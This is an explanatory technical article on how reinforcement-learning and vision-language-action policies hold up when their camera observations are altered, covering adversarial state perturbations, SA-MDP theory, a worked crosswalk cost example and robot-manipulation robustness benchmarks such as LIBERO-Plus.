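# Robustness of reinforcement learning policies to semantic perturbations of observations

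## What a policy sees and how its view can change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act in an environment from numerical rewards. The agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into actions. In modern systems the policy is usually a neural network, and its input is often a camera image or a video game screen. Such a network can perform well in its training conditions but fail when the scene looks different, such as in rain, in dim light, or on a table with a new cloth. It can also fail when someone gives it a realistic but false image. A semantic perturbation is a change to an observation that a person would describe as a change in the scene rather than as noise in the pixels. A policy is robust to such changes to the extent that it still completes its task when they occur.

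### A car at a crosswalk

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a car approaching a crosswalk to illustrate the problem. The car should brake because a pedestrian is ahead.

The *state* is how the world is at a given moment, including the car's position and speed, the pedestrian's place on the road, and the grip of the tyres. The *observation* is what the policy receives, here the image from the front camera, and it contains less information than the state. One frame does not show whether the pedestrian is walking or standing still. Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) faced the same problem in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, where they trained networks on game screens. Different internal states of the game could produce the same screen, so they gave the network the last four frames together.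 A decision problem in which the observation does not fully reveal the state is called a partially observable Markov decision process.

The *action* is what the agent does, for instance brake or drive on. After each action the environment moves to a new state and gives the agent a *reward*, a single number. The *return* is the total reward of an episode. Later rewards usually count for less, by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

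G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to maximize expected return. Many methods do this using the *action value* Q(s, a), the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following a given policy.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the car receives a reward of 1 for each step in which it moves forward and −100 for a collision, which ends the episode. Ten steps remain, γ is 0.9, and the pedestrian needs two steps to clear the road. If the car waits and then drives, its return is about 4.6. If it drives on at once, it hits the pedestrian on the second step and its return is −89. On an empty road, driving on would return about 6.5, and braking for one step about 5.5. If the pedestrian is erased from the camera image, a policy with perfectly accurate values for what the image shows will drive on, and the car's return will be −89 instead of 6.5. Better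 value estimates would not prevent this, because the error is in the input.

### How policies learn

A deep Q-network, or DQN, learns action values and takes the action with the highest one. The network of Mnih and colleagues received four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels and output one value for each available action. Its training rests on the Bellman equation,

Q*(s, a) = E[r + γ maxₐ′ Q*(s′, a′)],

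which states that the value of an action is the reward it brings now plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. The algorithm repeatedly moves the network's estimate of the left side towards the right side, using experiences it draws at random from a store of past play. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes a limit of the method: one architecture and one training procedure served every game, yet a network trained for one game could not play another well. DQNs on Atari games are still a standard target for attacks, and Sun and colleagues used them too.

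Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) let the current policy act for a while, estimate how much better or worse each action turned out than expected, and make the better ones more probable. To keep each update small, the objective gives no credit for moving the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one outside a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy gets 0 and the best run gets 1, the version with this limit averaged 0.82 and the version without it −0.39. PPO also handles continuous actions, such as a steering angle, which don't suit a DQN because it outputs a separate value for each action.

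Imitation learning needs no reward. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, people record demonstrations, and the network learns to predict the expert's action from the observation. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the rapid adoption of behaviour cloning for robots that handle objects. A car trained this way learns to brake when the image resembles those in which human drivers braked, but nothing in its training indicates how bad a collision is.

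A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is a large pretrained network that maps camera images and a written instruction to robot actions. It is pretrained on internet images and text and on robot demonstrations, so it first learns to act by imitation. Some teams then fine-tune it with rewards. Peng, Fu and colleagues (2026) use PPO for this in *What to Ignore, What to React*. Two VLAs with the same name may therefore have been trained differently, and a robustness result for one may not hold for the other.

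A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step. During training, a fixed procedure repeatedly adds a little random noise to a real image, and a network learns to predict the noise. Starting from pure noise, the trained network can then produce a new image that resembles the training data. If it is also given the last few frames, it can produce a plausible next frame. The same technique can generate movements, and *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that recent VLAs increasingly use diffusion or a related method, flow matching, to produce their actions. In this literature, "diffusion" can therefore refer to the policy itself, the source of a false image or a defence against one.

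### A false observation in an unchanged world

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes the problem. When the true state is s, an adversary shows the agent ν(s) instead. The agent draws its action from π(a | ν(s)), the probabilities its policy π assigns to actions when it receives ν(s), but the environment's next state depends on that action and the true state s. The paper gives the example of a car that plans a sensible route from its GPS position, but drives into a wall because that position is wrong. Many papers call this a "state perturbation", although the adversary changes the agent's observation and not the state.

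Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) point out in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* that an altered observation affects the rest of an episode only if it changes the decision at that step. If the car brakes despite the false image, the attack has achieved nothing. If it drives on, the car is closer to the pedestrian in the next true state, and the next decision starts from there.

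A policy's mistakes change what it observes next, whereas an image classifier that mislabels a stop sign receives the same next photograph as it would have anyway. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed how much a policy's mistakes can compound. An imitator that errs with probability ε on the situations its expert visited can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps, because a first mistake may lead it to observations that the demonstrations never covered. With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, the bound is 100 mistakes, one at every step, while independent errors would give one mistake on average.

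That is a worst case. Where an expert could get back on course within a few steps, methods that also train on situations the learner itself reaches can keep the growth proportional to T. A car that brakes needlessly for one frame loses only a moment, but it cannot undo entering a crosswalk. The worst case is harsher for continuous actions, where *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that errors can grow exponentially with episode length even in simple, stable control systems, though expert data that spread widely enough prevent this. These theorems concern errors a policy makes on its own, not those an adversary causes. But a wrong action leads to the same state whatever caused it, so a one-frame perturbation can also start errors that compound.

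Many robots trained by imitation predict a short sequence of actions and execute part of it before they use a new image. Zeng and colleagues put the longest of these stretches in leading systems at half a second to a second. If the robot predicts from a bad image, that image affects every movement until it uses a new one. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour would cover 7 to 14 metres in that time.

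Changing the scene itself can alter the state or the dynamics as well as the image. If the pedestrian really steps back onto the pavement, the state and the image both change, and driving on becomes the right action. If the road freezes, the same braking command has a different effect. Schott and colleagues class this as a change in the dynamics, which affects what happens next even if the policy chooses the same action. Paint on the asphalt or a patch on a road sign is an intermediate case, because it is physically present but affects the car only through the camera. Real rain affects both the image and the tyres' grip, so a test that only adds rain to the image misses the effect on grip.

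| Case | True state | Camera image | Right action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary approach | Pedestrian on the road | Pedestrian visible | Brake |
| Dusk | Pedestrian on the road | Pedestrian visible, darker scene | Brake |
| Attacker edits the image | Pedestrian on the road | Empty crosswalk | Brake |
| Pedestrian leaves | Empty road | Empty crosswalk | Drive on |

The last two rows can have identical images but require opposite actions, so a policy that acts on the current image alone cannot be right in both. To distinguish them, it needs other information, such as earlier frames or a second sensor.

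### The first attacks: small changes to pixels

Research on attacked observations began with much smaller changes called norm-bounded perturbations, which alter pixel values by no more than a fixed limit ε under some measure of distance. The usual measure is the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel. The ℓ1 norm limits the sum of the absolute changes, so it permits large changes to a few pixels. The ℓ2 norm limits the Euclidean length of the change.

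In 2017 several groups carried such attacks over from image classification. Schott and colleagues give priority to Behzadan and Munir, who attacked DQNs. Kos and Song published *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) concurrently with the best-known of these papers, by Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*. Huang and colleagues attacked policies for four Atari games that they had trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, DQN among them. Their method, the fast gradient sign method, computes for each pixel whether making it brighter or darker would push the policy away from its preferred action, then moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction:

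η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here η is the perturbation, x is the image, and J is a loss that rises as the policy's output moves away from its preferred action. Each pixel changes only slightly, but every change is chosen to raise J, and the effects add up over thousands of pixels.

With pixel values between 0 and 1, adversarial perturbations of at most 0.001 per pixel often cut the score by half or more. These changes are so small that the original and perturbed images would be identical if stored in 8-bit format. The attacker did not always need access to the policy, because perturbations computed against one policy often harmed another that had learned the same game with a different algorithm, though less strongly.

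The size of a change in pixels is a poor guide to what the change means. In one of their examples, the most damaging change to a frame of Pong under the ℓ1 limit was to draw a second, false ball below the real one. For an input of four 84-by-84 frames, an ℓ1 budget with an ε of 0.001 is enough to turn about 28 pixels from black to white, and a ball in Pong needs no more than a handful. Dusk, by contrast, changes nearly every pixel by a large amount but leaves the pedestrian in the same place.

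### What counts as "semantic"

Researchers who moved beyond norm limits have used the word "semantic" in two ways. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, applies it to changes in brightness and contrast, blur, compression artefacts, slight shifts of perspective, rotations of a few degrees and displacements of a pixel or two. Unlike the attacks of 2017, these changes require no knowledge of the policy, and some can occur without an attacker, for example when a camera is knocked or the sky clouds over.

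Sun and colleagues reserve the word "semantic" for changes that matter to the decision. They compare a driving scene under pixel noise, under a rotation of three degrees and with the pedestrians removed, and count only the removal as a change in "decision-related semantics". They acknowledge that simple transformations alter semantics that are "visually significant but not domain-specific". Their formal definition is looser. Under it, a false image is semantically different if the state nearest to it, among those the environment can actually produce, is not the true one. An image that moves a pedestrian half a step to the left would therefore count as semantically different, even though the car should still brake.

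One use of the term concerns where a change comes from, and the other concerns how it affects the right action. From here on, "semantic perturbation" covers both, and two terms from Peng and colleagues distinguish them. A *task-preserving* change leaves the right action the same. Their examples for a robot arm are new objects in the scene, a different table texture and a moved camera. A *task-altering* change affects observed content that the right action depends on, such as the position of the object to grasp. The removed pedestrian is also a task-altering change, although the attacker has altered only the content of the image and not the road.

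*Beyond Appearance Shifts* (Liu, You et al., 2026) draws nearly the same line between "task-preserving" and "semantic-breaking" changes, but also applies it to the instruction. Rewording the instruction preserves the task, while asking for orange juice instead of milk breaks it. In tests on simulated household tasks, π0.5, a VLA trained on demonstrations, failed more often under both kinds of change. Changing the lighting lowered its success rate from 98% to 89%. Swapping the object it had to fetch lowered it from 98.5% to 34%, and in such cases it typically failed by continuing with the old task.

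Which label fits an image operation depends on the task and on what the operation alters. A hue shift that turns grey pavement brown is task-preserving for the car at the crosswalk, but the same shift may not be if it is applied to a traffic light.

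## Stating which changes the policy must withstand

A policy can work at dusk and still fail when an attacker edits its camera image, so a claim that it is robust means little unless it lists the changes the policy must withstand. Whoever builds or commissions the policy should write that list before training starts. For each change, it should state how often the change occurs or who chooses it, what information still reaches the policy unaltered, and what return is good enough. Some requirements are impossible to meet with the available sensors, and a calculation can show this before anyone pays for training.

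### Average and worst-case return

Let J(π, c) be the expected return of policy π when the change c acts on its observations. Results for many changes can be combined into one number in two ways:

Average(π) = E[J(π, c)], with c drawn from a distribution D

Worst(π) = min J(π, c), over all c in a set C

Measuring average robustness requires a probability for every change. Worst-case robustness is the policy's performance under the most harmful allowed change, so measuring it requires only a list of the allowed changes. The worst case still depends on probabilities, because J(π, c) is an average over everything else that varies, such as when a pedestrian steps out.

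Average and worst-case performance can rank policies differently. In a made-up example, a delivery robot works in clear weather on 80% of days, in rain on 18% and in fog on 2%. Policy A completes 98%, 90% and 40% of its deliveries in these conditions, and policy B completes 94%, 93% and 90%. Policy A has the higher average, 95.4% against 93.7%, but its worst case is 40%, against 90% for policy B.

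The average is a suitable measure for weather because weather does not respond to the policy. Weather records can show how often each condition occurs, and a rare failure stays rare. An attacker can study the policy and choose images that make it fail, so a failure that random conditions would trigger once in a million frames may occur in every episode. The change c is then a strategy for choosing images as the episode unfolds, which no distribution fixed in advance can describe.

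Han, Su and colleagues (2022), in *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, measured the effects of random and adversarial noise on a simulated task in which three agents must cover three landmarks without colliding. Policies from MADDPG, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for several agents, averaged a return of −389 with accurate observations, −488 with random noise, and −538 with noise from an adversary trained to lower the return. These agents act on positions rather than images, so the gap between random and adversarial noise may be a different size for a policy that uses a camera.

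The worst case can also be the right measure when there is no attacker. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) applies the same mathematics to natural sensor noise. If a robot has to work in fog, its owner may want a minimum success rate in fog, even if foggy days are rare. A requirement can combine the average and the worst case by averaging over the scenes within each kind of weather and then setting a minimum for the worst kind.

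### An adversary that chooses the observation

In the partially observable decision process of the previous section, each state produces each observation with a fixed probability, so the process can express an average requirement but not a worst-case one, where the adversary's choice depends on the policy. Zhang and colleagues therefore defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), which adds a set B(s) for every state s to the usual states, actions, rewards, transition probabilities and discount factor. B(s) contains the states that the adversary may show the agent when the true state is s.

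At each step the adversary picks a false state ŝ from B(s), the agent acts on ŝ, and the environment moves on from s. The worst-case value of a fixed policy π is

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

Here p(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and R is the reward for that step. The false state appears only as the policy's input, while the true state determines everything else, including which false states the adversary can use next.

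Zhang and colleagues prove that applying this equation repeatedly converges to a single answer. They also show that the adversary faces an ordinary decision problem, whose actions are false states and whose reward is the negative of the agent's. An evaluator can therefore compute the worst case exactly for a small problem. When a policy acts on images, there are too many states to enumerate, so the evaluator has to search for a strong attack instead, and a failed search does not rule out a stronger one.

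The choice of B(s) is the main part of the requirement. Zhang and colleagues usually restrict B(s) to neighbours of s, such as positions within a sensor's margin of error, and note that the problem can become trivial if the adversary may show anything. For images, researchers have mostly used norm-bounded perturbations, so B(s) contains only images within a small distance ε of the true one. If the true image shows a pedestrian on a crosswalk, this set does not include an image of the empty crosswalk, so a guarantee for the set does not cover erasing the pedestrian. To cover erasure, the requirement has to add the image of the empty crosswalk to B(s).

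The requirement should also state what the attacker knows and how often it can act. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Sun and Zheng, 2024) assumes an attacker that knows the policy and the environment and can alter every observation. Sun and colleagues also test attacks on a quarter of the steps. Zhang and colleagues' theory covers an adversary that always shows the same false state for the same true state, and they leave adversaries with memory to later work.

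An SA-MDP also does not change the dynamics. "Robust reinforcement learning" often refers to a different model, the robust Markov decision process, in which the agent sees the true state but the transition probabilities may be the worst in some set. Modeling real rain requires both, a robust MDP for the slippery road and an SA-MDP for the water on the camera lens.

### Why no policy may be best from every state

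In an ordinary Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, at least one policy is optimal from every starting state. Zhang and colleagues show with a three-state example that an SA-MDP may have no such policy.

The states form a ring, and in each one the agent can stay or move on to the next. The reward is 1 for staying in state 2 or 3 or for moving from state 1, and 0 otherwise. The discount factor is 0.99, so a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 100. The adversary may show any of the three states at any time.

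| Policy | Worst-case return from state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move in state 1, stay in 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |
| Flip a coin | 50 | 50 | 50 |

The policy in the first row would earn 100 from every state if it observed the true state. The adversary prevents this by showing state 2 when the agent is in state 1, so the agent stays and earns nothing, and by showing state 1 when the agent is in state 2 or 3, so it moves and earns nothing. The other three policies ignore their observations, so the adversary cannot affect them.

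No policy is best from every state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as the always-stay policy does, so it would have to stay whenever it sees either of them. It would also have to stay whenever it sees state 1, because otherwise the adversary could show it state 1 while it is in state 2 or 3 and sometimes make it leave. Only the always-stay policy meets these conditions, but it earns 0 from state 1, where a coin earns 50. The example also shows that randomness can help, since no deterministic policy does at least as well as the coin in all three states, whereas in an ordinary decision process some deterministic policy always matches a random one.

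A weaker aim is still achievable if the requirement states how often episodes start in each state. The aim is then to maximize the worst-case value averaged over starting states:

Σ Pr(s₀) Ṽ(s₀), summed over all starting states s₀

If episodes are equally likely to start in any of the three states, always staying scores 66.7 and the coin scores 50. If 80% of episodes start in state 1 and the rest start in the other two, always staying scores 20 and the coin still scores 50.

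According to Sun and colleagues, *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Uncertainty* (He, Han and colleagues, 2023) shows that a policy that optimizes expected return under such perturbations can be found when the initial state distribution is known. Han and colleagues give the definition above and prove that at least one policy attains the maximum when states and actions are finite. Both papers mainly concern several agents, each with its own adversary. For that setting, He and colleagues prove that a robust equilibrium, in which no agent or adversary gains by changing its policy alone, exists under certain conditions. Han and colleagues give a counterexample showing that one does not always exist.

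These results establish that a best policy exists, but finding one for a car with a camera is much harder. They also affect how to write the requirement, because the best policy can depend on the starting situations. A car that meets pedestrians at one crossing in ten may need a different policy from a car that meets them at one in a thousand.

### Acting on a set of possible states

Under a worst-case requirement, the agent must treat each observation as standing for a set of possible true states. An example from He and colleagues is a robot that must pass an obstacle on the way to its goal. If the robot treats its reading of the obstacle's position as exact, it takes the shortest path that just clears that position, and a small error causes a crash. If it steers around the whole region where the obstacle could be, given that reading, it arrives safely but takes a longer route, even when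 the reading is exact.

Sun and Zheng turn this idea into a rule for choosing actions. They treat the problem as a game in which the agent commits to a policy first and the attacker then responds to it. Since a policy that is best from every state may not exist, they settle for an approximation. When the agent observes s̃, it takes the action

a = argmaxₐ min Q(s̄, a), over all s̄ in B(s̃)

For each action, the agent finds the possible true state that would give the worst outcome, then chooses the action whose worst outcome is least bad. This can be too cautious, because the actual state and the worst-case state both lie within ε of the observation and can therefore be up to 2ε apart.

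Past observations can shrink the set of possible states. Sun and Zheng keep only the states that are both compatible with the current observation and reachable from the states that were possible a moment earlier. If the car had a clean view of a pedestrian in the middle of the road a tenth of a second ago, an empty road is no longer possible, whatever the camera now shows. This calculation is infeasible for images, so they approximate it with a recurrent network, which carries a memory from one step to the next. How much this helps depends on whether the attacker also controlled the earlier frames, so the requirement should specify which frames the attacker can change.

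### Testing whether an image shows a different state

Sun and colleagues define semantic change independently of the size of the perturbation. They treat the image itself as the state, and call a state *valid* if some policy can reach it from the environment's starting states. In Pong, a frame with the ball in mid-court is valid, but a frame with random speckles is not. A *realistic* state lies within a chosen distance of some valid state. A false observation is semantically different from the true state s if a valid state other than s is nearest to it, or tied for nearest.

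In a simplified example from Pong, a frame has 84 by 84 pixels, each either black (0) or white (1). Brightening every black pixel to 0.2 leaves it closer to 0 than to 1 and doesn't change the white ones, so the nearest valid frame is still the original. Under the test, this is not a semantic change. Sun and colleagues want this result because the ball keeps its position relative to both paddles and the right move is the same.

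If we instead restore the brightness and draw the ball ten pixels higher, in a position it could have reached in play, the false frame is valid. Its nearest valid state is then itself, not the true frame, so the test reports a semantic change. If the ball covers four pixels, moving it changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about 2.8, while the brightening changed it by about 17. Any distance limit loose enough to allow the harmless brightening would therefore also allow the harmful movement of the ball.

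The definition has weaknesses. Brightening the black pixels beyond 0.5 would make them closer to white than to black, so the nearest valid frame might no longer be the original, even though a person could still see the ball. The set of valid states is also usually unknown. In its place, Sun and colleagues judge realism with an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean images, which tends to reproduce unfamiliar ones badly. They also define history alignment, which concerns how well false images fit the agent's earlier observations, and trajectory faithfulness, which concerns how well they fit the true scene.

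A more serious problem is that the test ignores whether a change should affect the policy's decision, as with the pedestrian moved half a step to the left. In a simulator that renders both noon and dusk, if it is noon and the policy is shown the same crosswalk at dusk, even that counts as a semantic change.

### Task-preserving and task-altering changes

A requirement for a policy needs a definition that refers to actions. Let d(o) be the state that an observation o depicts, and A*(s) the set of best actions in state s. A change that turns o into o′ is task-preserving if

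A*(d(o′)) = A*(d(o))

and task-altering if the two sets differ. The comparison is between what the image showed before the change and what it shows afterwards, so the definition also works for a false image.

| Change to the image | Nearest valid state is the true one | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Pong frame slightly brighter | Yes | Task-preserving |
| Ball one pixel higher, same paddle move still best | No | Task-preserving |
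| Ball moved from above the paddle to below it | No | Task-altering |
| Noon shown as dusk, pedestrian still visible | No | Task-preserving |
| Pedestrian erased | No | Task-altering |

Peng and colleagues want a robot arm's action probabilities to stay roughly the same under a task-preserving change and to differ meaningfully under a task-altering one, and they build training objectives for both. In practice they sort changes by type, so a new table texture counts as task-preserving and a moved target as task-altering. Sorting by type is easier than using the best actions, which nobody can compute for a real robot. But it is only approximate, because a very small shift of the target may not change the right movement.

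In these experiments, the simulator moves the target before rendering the new image, so the arm should follow the image. But an attacker could present the same image without moving the target. As at the crosswalk, the same image then requires a different action in each case, so the requirement has to either state which case has priority or give the arm another source of information.

### The crosswalk in numbers

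An invented example shows the downside of that choice. A car makes one decision, from one camera image, about whether to brake at a crosswalk. A pedestrian is present with probability 0.1. Braking carries a penalty of 1 and always prevents a collision. A collision carries a penalty of 100, and driving over an empty crosswalk carries no penalty.

With clean images, the car brakes only when the camera shows a pedestrian, so its expected cost is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If an attacker erases every pedestrian from the images, the same policy never brakes, and its expected cost rises to 0.1 × 100 = 10. A car that brakes at every crosswalk has an expected cost of 1 in both cases. No policy that relies on the camera alone can do better than 1 against complete erasure, because every image is then the same and driving on has an expected cost of 10.

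Suppose now that the attacker erases a pedestrian with probability q. The car always brakes when the image shows a pedestrian, so the only open choice is what to do when the crosswalk looks empty. Such an image arises from an erased pedestrian with probability 0.1q and from a truly empty road with probability 0.9. Braking is cheaper if

100 × 0.1q > 1 × (0.1q + 0.9)

which holds when q is greater than 1/11, or about 9%. At that point the chance that an apparently empty crosswalk hides a pedestrian is 1%, which balances a cost of 1 against a cost of 100.

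If erasure happens at random in 1% of cases, perhaps because of a faulty camera, trusting the image gives an average penalty of 0.199, far less than braking everywhere. If an attacker chooses when erasure happens, the worst case is complete erasure (q = 1), and braking everywhere is the better policy. The cautious rule of Sun and Zheng also leads to braking if the set of possible states includes a hidden pedestrian, because the worst penalty is 100 for driving and 1 for braking. Unlike the expected penalty, this rule doesn't depend on how likely a pedestrian is. If pedestrians were present at only 1% of crosswalks, braking at an apparently empty one would never give a lower expected penalty than driving, even under complete erasure.

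The car could also have a radar that the attacker cannot tamper with. The radar misses 5% of pedestrians and never gives a false alarm. The car brakes if either sensor detects someone. Under complete erasure, it brakes for 95% of pedestrians and hits the rest, so the cost is 0.1 × (0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 100) = 0.595.

| Policy | Cost with clean images | Cost if every pedestrian is erased |
|---|---|---|
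| Trust the camera | 0.1 | 10 |
| Always brake | 1 | 1 |
| Brake if camera or radar detects a pedestrian | 0.1 | 0.595 |

If the cost must be at most 0.6 under complete erasure, the car needs the radar or something like it, and its builder can know this before training anything. The same arithmetic gives the radar's maximum miss rate: if it missed more than about 9% of pedestrians, using it under complete erasure would be worse than braking at every crosswalk.

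Training can help with dusk because the darker image still contains the pedestrian, and the network can learn to detect pedestrians in poor light. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound that supports this approach. The adversary can reduce a policy's return by at most a constant times the largest difference between the policy's action probabilities in a state s and in any state of B(s), so it cannot reduce the return at all if those probabilities are identical. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the constant is 19,802, but no policy can lose more than 100. The bound is therefore informative only if the probabilities differ by less than about half a percentage point.

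Whether a policy should be constant over B(s) depends on what B(s) contains. If it contains the same crosswalk and pedestrian in different light, a constant policy that brakes at noon also brakes at dusk. If it also contains the empty crosswalk, a constant policy must act the same whether or not a pedestrian is there, and more training or a larger network cannot change that.

The damage comes from making two different true states look the same. Han and colleagues prove that if the adversary replaces each state with another according to a fixed one-to-one mapping, the problem becomes an ordinary one again. An adversary that always erased real pedestrians and always painted false ones onto empty roads would be using such a mapping. A car trained against it could learn to brake at crosswalks that look empty, and its cost would return to 0.1. If the adversary only erases pedestrians, occupied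 and empty crosswalks produce the same image, and training cannot teach the car to tell them apart from that image.

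## Measuring a policy under changed scenes

To test whether a policy withstands a change on the list, an evaluator runs the policy with and without the change and compares the results. The crosswalk example needed only simple arithmetic, but nobody can calculate how a real policy will respond to dusk or a new tablecloth.

### The test procedure

In *LIBERO-MOR*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) ran such a test on seven VLAs trained by imitation. They used LIBERO, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm carries out 40 household tasks, such as placing a soup can in a basket. They applied 22 changes, each at three severities, to the images, the instruction, the arm's readings of its own position, its movements and the objects around it. For example, motion blur smears the image over 5, 9 or 15 pixels, and an obstruction covers 10%, 20% or 40% of it. For each task they ran five clean episodes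 from different starting conditions, then repeated each episode once for every change at every severity, with the same start, goal and success check. This makes 200 clean and 13,200 changed episodes per policy.

Because only one factor changes at a time, the evaluator can tell which one caused a failure. Testing at several severities shows where failure begins. Under mild motion blur, the VLAs OpenVLA-OFT and TBD-VLA kept 60.5% and about 68% of their clean success rates. Under strong blur, TBD-VLA still kept about 68%, but OpenVLA-OFT kept only 2.2%. Tested only under mild blur, the two would have looked similar.

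When a change affects only how the scene looks, holding the task fixed has a precise meaning. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, write O(o | s) for the probability that state s produces observation o under a given visual setting. A policy π that acts on the current image then behaves in state s like

π′(a | s) = Σₒ π(a | o) O(o | s)

They prove that π has the same return under that visual setting as π′ has when it observes the true state. In an invented example, a car brakes for a pedestrian with probability 0.99 if the image is clear and 0.5 if there is glare. If glare affects 10% of images at noon and 60% at sunset, the car brakes with probability 0.94 at noon and 0.70 at sunset. The road and the penalties are the same at both times, so the whole difference in return comes from this difference in braking.

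The number of episodes limits how small a difference a test can detect. If a policy succeeds in about half of 200 independent episodes, the 95% margin of error is about 7 percentage points, compared with about 22 for 20 episodes. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) checked claims of record scores on LIBERO and found that the published averages were enough to prove a significant gain in only 19.8% of cases. More of the gains may be real, but proving that would require results for individual episodes.

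Running more episodes gives a more precise measurement of one trained network, but training again from another random seed can produce a network with different weaknesses. *La-JEPA* (Clémente, Xue and colleagues, 2026) trained the same small imitation policy from three seeds. Its success rate varied by 0.1 points on LIBERO but by 2.2 points in the randomized scenes of RoboTwin 2.0, another simulated benchmark. Comparing training methods therefore requires training several networks with each method.

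### Scores and image distances

The basic score is the success rate, the share of episodes in which the policy completes its task. It does not measure how the policy does so, and a robot that knocks over a glass while reaching for a mug may still count as successful. Return can include such side effects, but it can also obscure whether the policy completed the task. Cherepanov and colleagues trained policies with PPO to play a simple platform game. Under some visual changes, the character still moved forward but could not complete the task, so the researchers report distance, progress and success as well as return.

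If S₀ is the clean score, S the score under a change and S_min the lowest possible score, there are three ways to express the loss:

Drop = S₀ − S

Retention = S / S₀

Normalised impact = (S₀ − S) / (S₀ − S_min)

For a success rate, the lowest possible score is 0, so the normalised impact is 1 minus the retention. This doesn't hold when scores can be negative, as in Pong, where they run from −21 to 21. If a change lowers a policy's Pong score from 20 to −1, the retention is a meaningless −5%, but the normalised impact is 0.51, about half of the possible loss.

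Normalised impact doesn't show how good the policy was to begin with. A fall from 90% to 45% and a fall from 20% to 10% both have an impact of 0.5. The clean score alone is also insufficient. In tests by Chen and colleagues, AVA-VLA scored 95% in clean scenes and CogACT 94%, but under the changes AVA-VLA scored 49.7% and CogACT 58.3%. A useful report gives the clean score, the changed score and the drop for every factor.

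Some papers also report how much the image changed. The structural similarity index, SSIM, compares the same small window in two images:

SSIM = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂) / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the mean brightness of the window in each image, σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances, σ₁₂ is the covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the fraction stable. The final score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

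Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) passes two images through a pretrained image-recognition network and adds up the weighted differences between the features the network computes for each. The weights come from human judgements of which images look alike. Identical images score 0, and a higher score means a larger difference.

Neither measure takes the task into account. In the simplified Pong frame from the previous section, brightening every black pixel to 0.2 does not change the correct move, but with the usual constants it lowers SSIM almost to 0. Moving the four-pixel ball can reverse the correct move, but it affects only about 5% of the windows, so SSIM stays near 0.95. LPIPS is closer to human perception, but it also averages over the image, so a small object that determines the correct action has little effect on the score. Both measures can describe the size of an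 edit or reveal that it altered more than intended, but they cannot show whether the policy should act differently.

### LIBERO-Plus: seven factors

Early benchmarks of visual change tested policies trained by reinforcement learning. The Distracting Control Suite (2021), by Stone and colleagues, added distracting backgrounds, colours and camera movements to simulated control tasks. They found that combined distractions reduced performance more than their separate effects suggested. RL-ViGen (2023) covered more kinds of tasks, including walking, handling objects, navigation and driving. It changed textures, lighting, viewpoints, layouts and the robots.

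For VLAs, the most widely used successor is *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a set of changed LIBERO tasks. *LIBERO-Plus* tested ten policies under changes to seven factors. All ten learned by imitation, and one, RIPT-VLA, is a version of OpenVLA-OFT further trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for success. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| Policy | Clean | Camera position | Arm's starting pose | Instruction wording | Light | Background | Sensor noise | Object layout |
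|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, no wrist camera | 95.3 | 16.8 | 43.7 | 73.2 | 68.2 | 92.5 | 51.4 | 72.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one network for all tasks | 97.6 | 57.9 | 30.6 | 83.6 | 91.6 | 83.6 | 76.3 | 73.2 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
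| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 63.3 | 73.0 | 67.7 | 75.8 | 70.3 |
| Nora | 87.9 | 4.0 | 41.1 | 67.0 | 31.0 | 50.5 | 17.6 | 63.9 |
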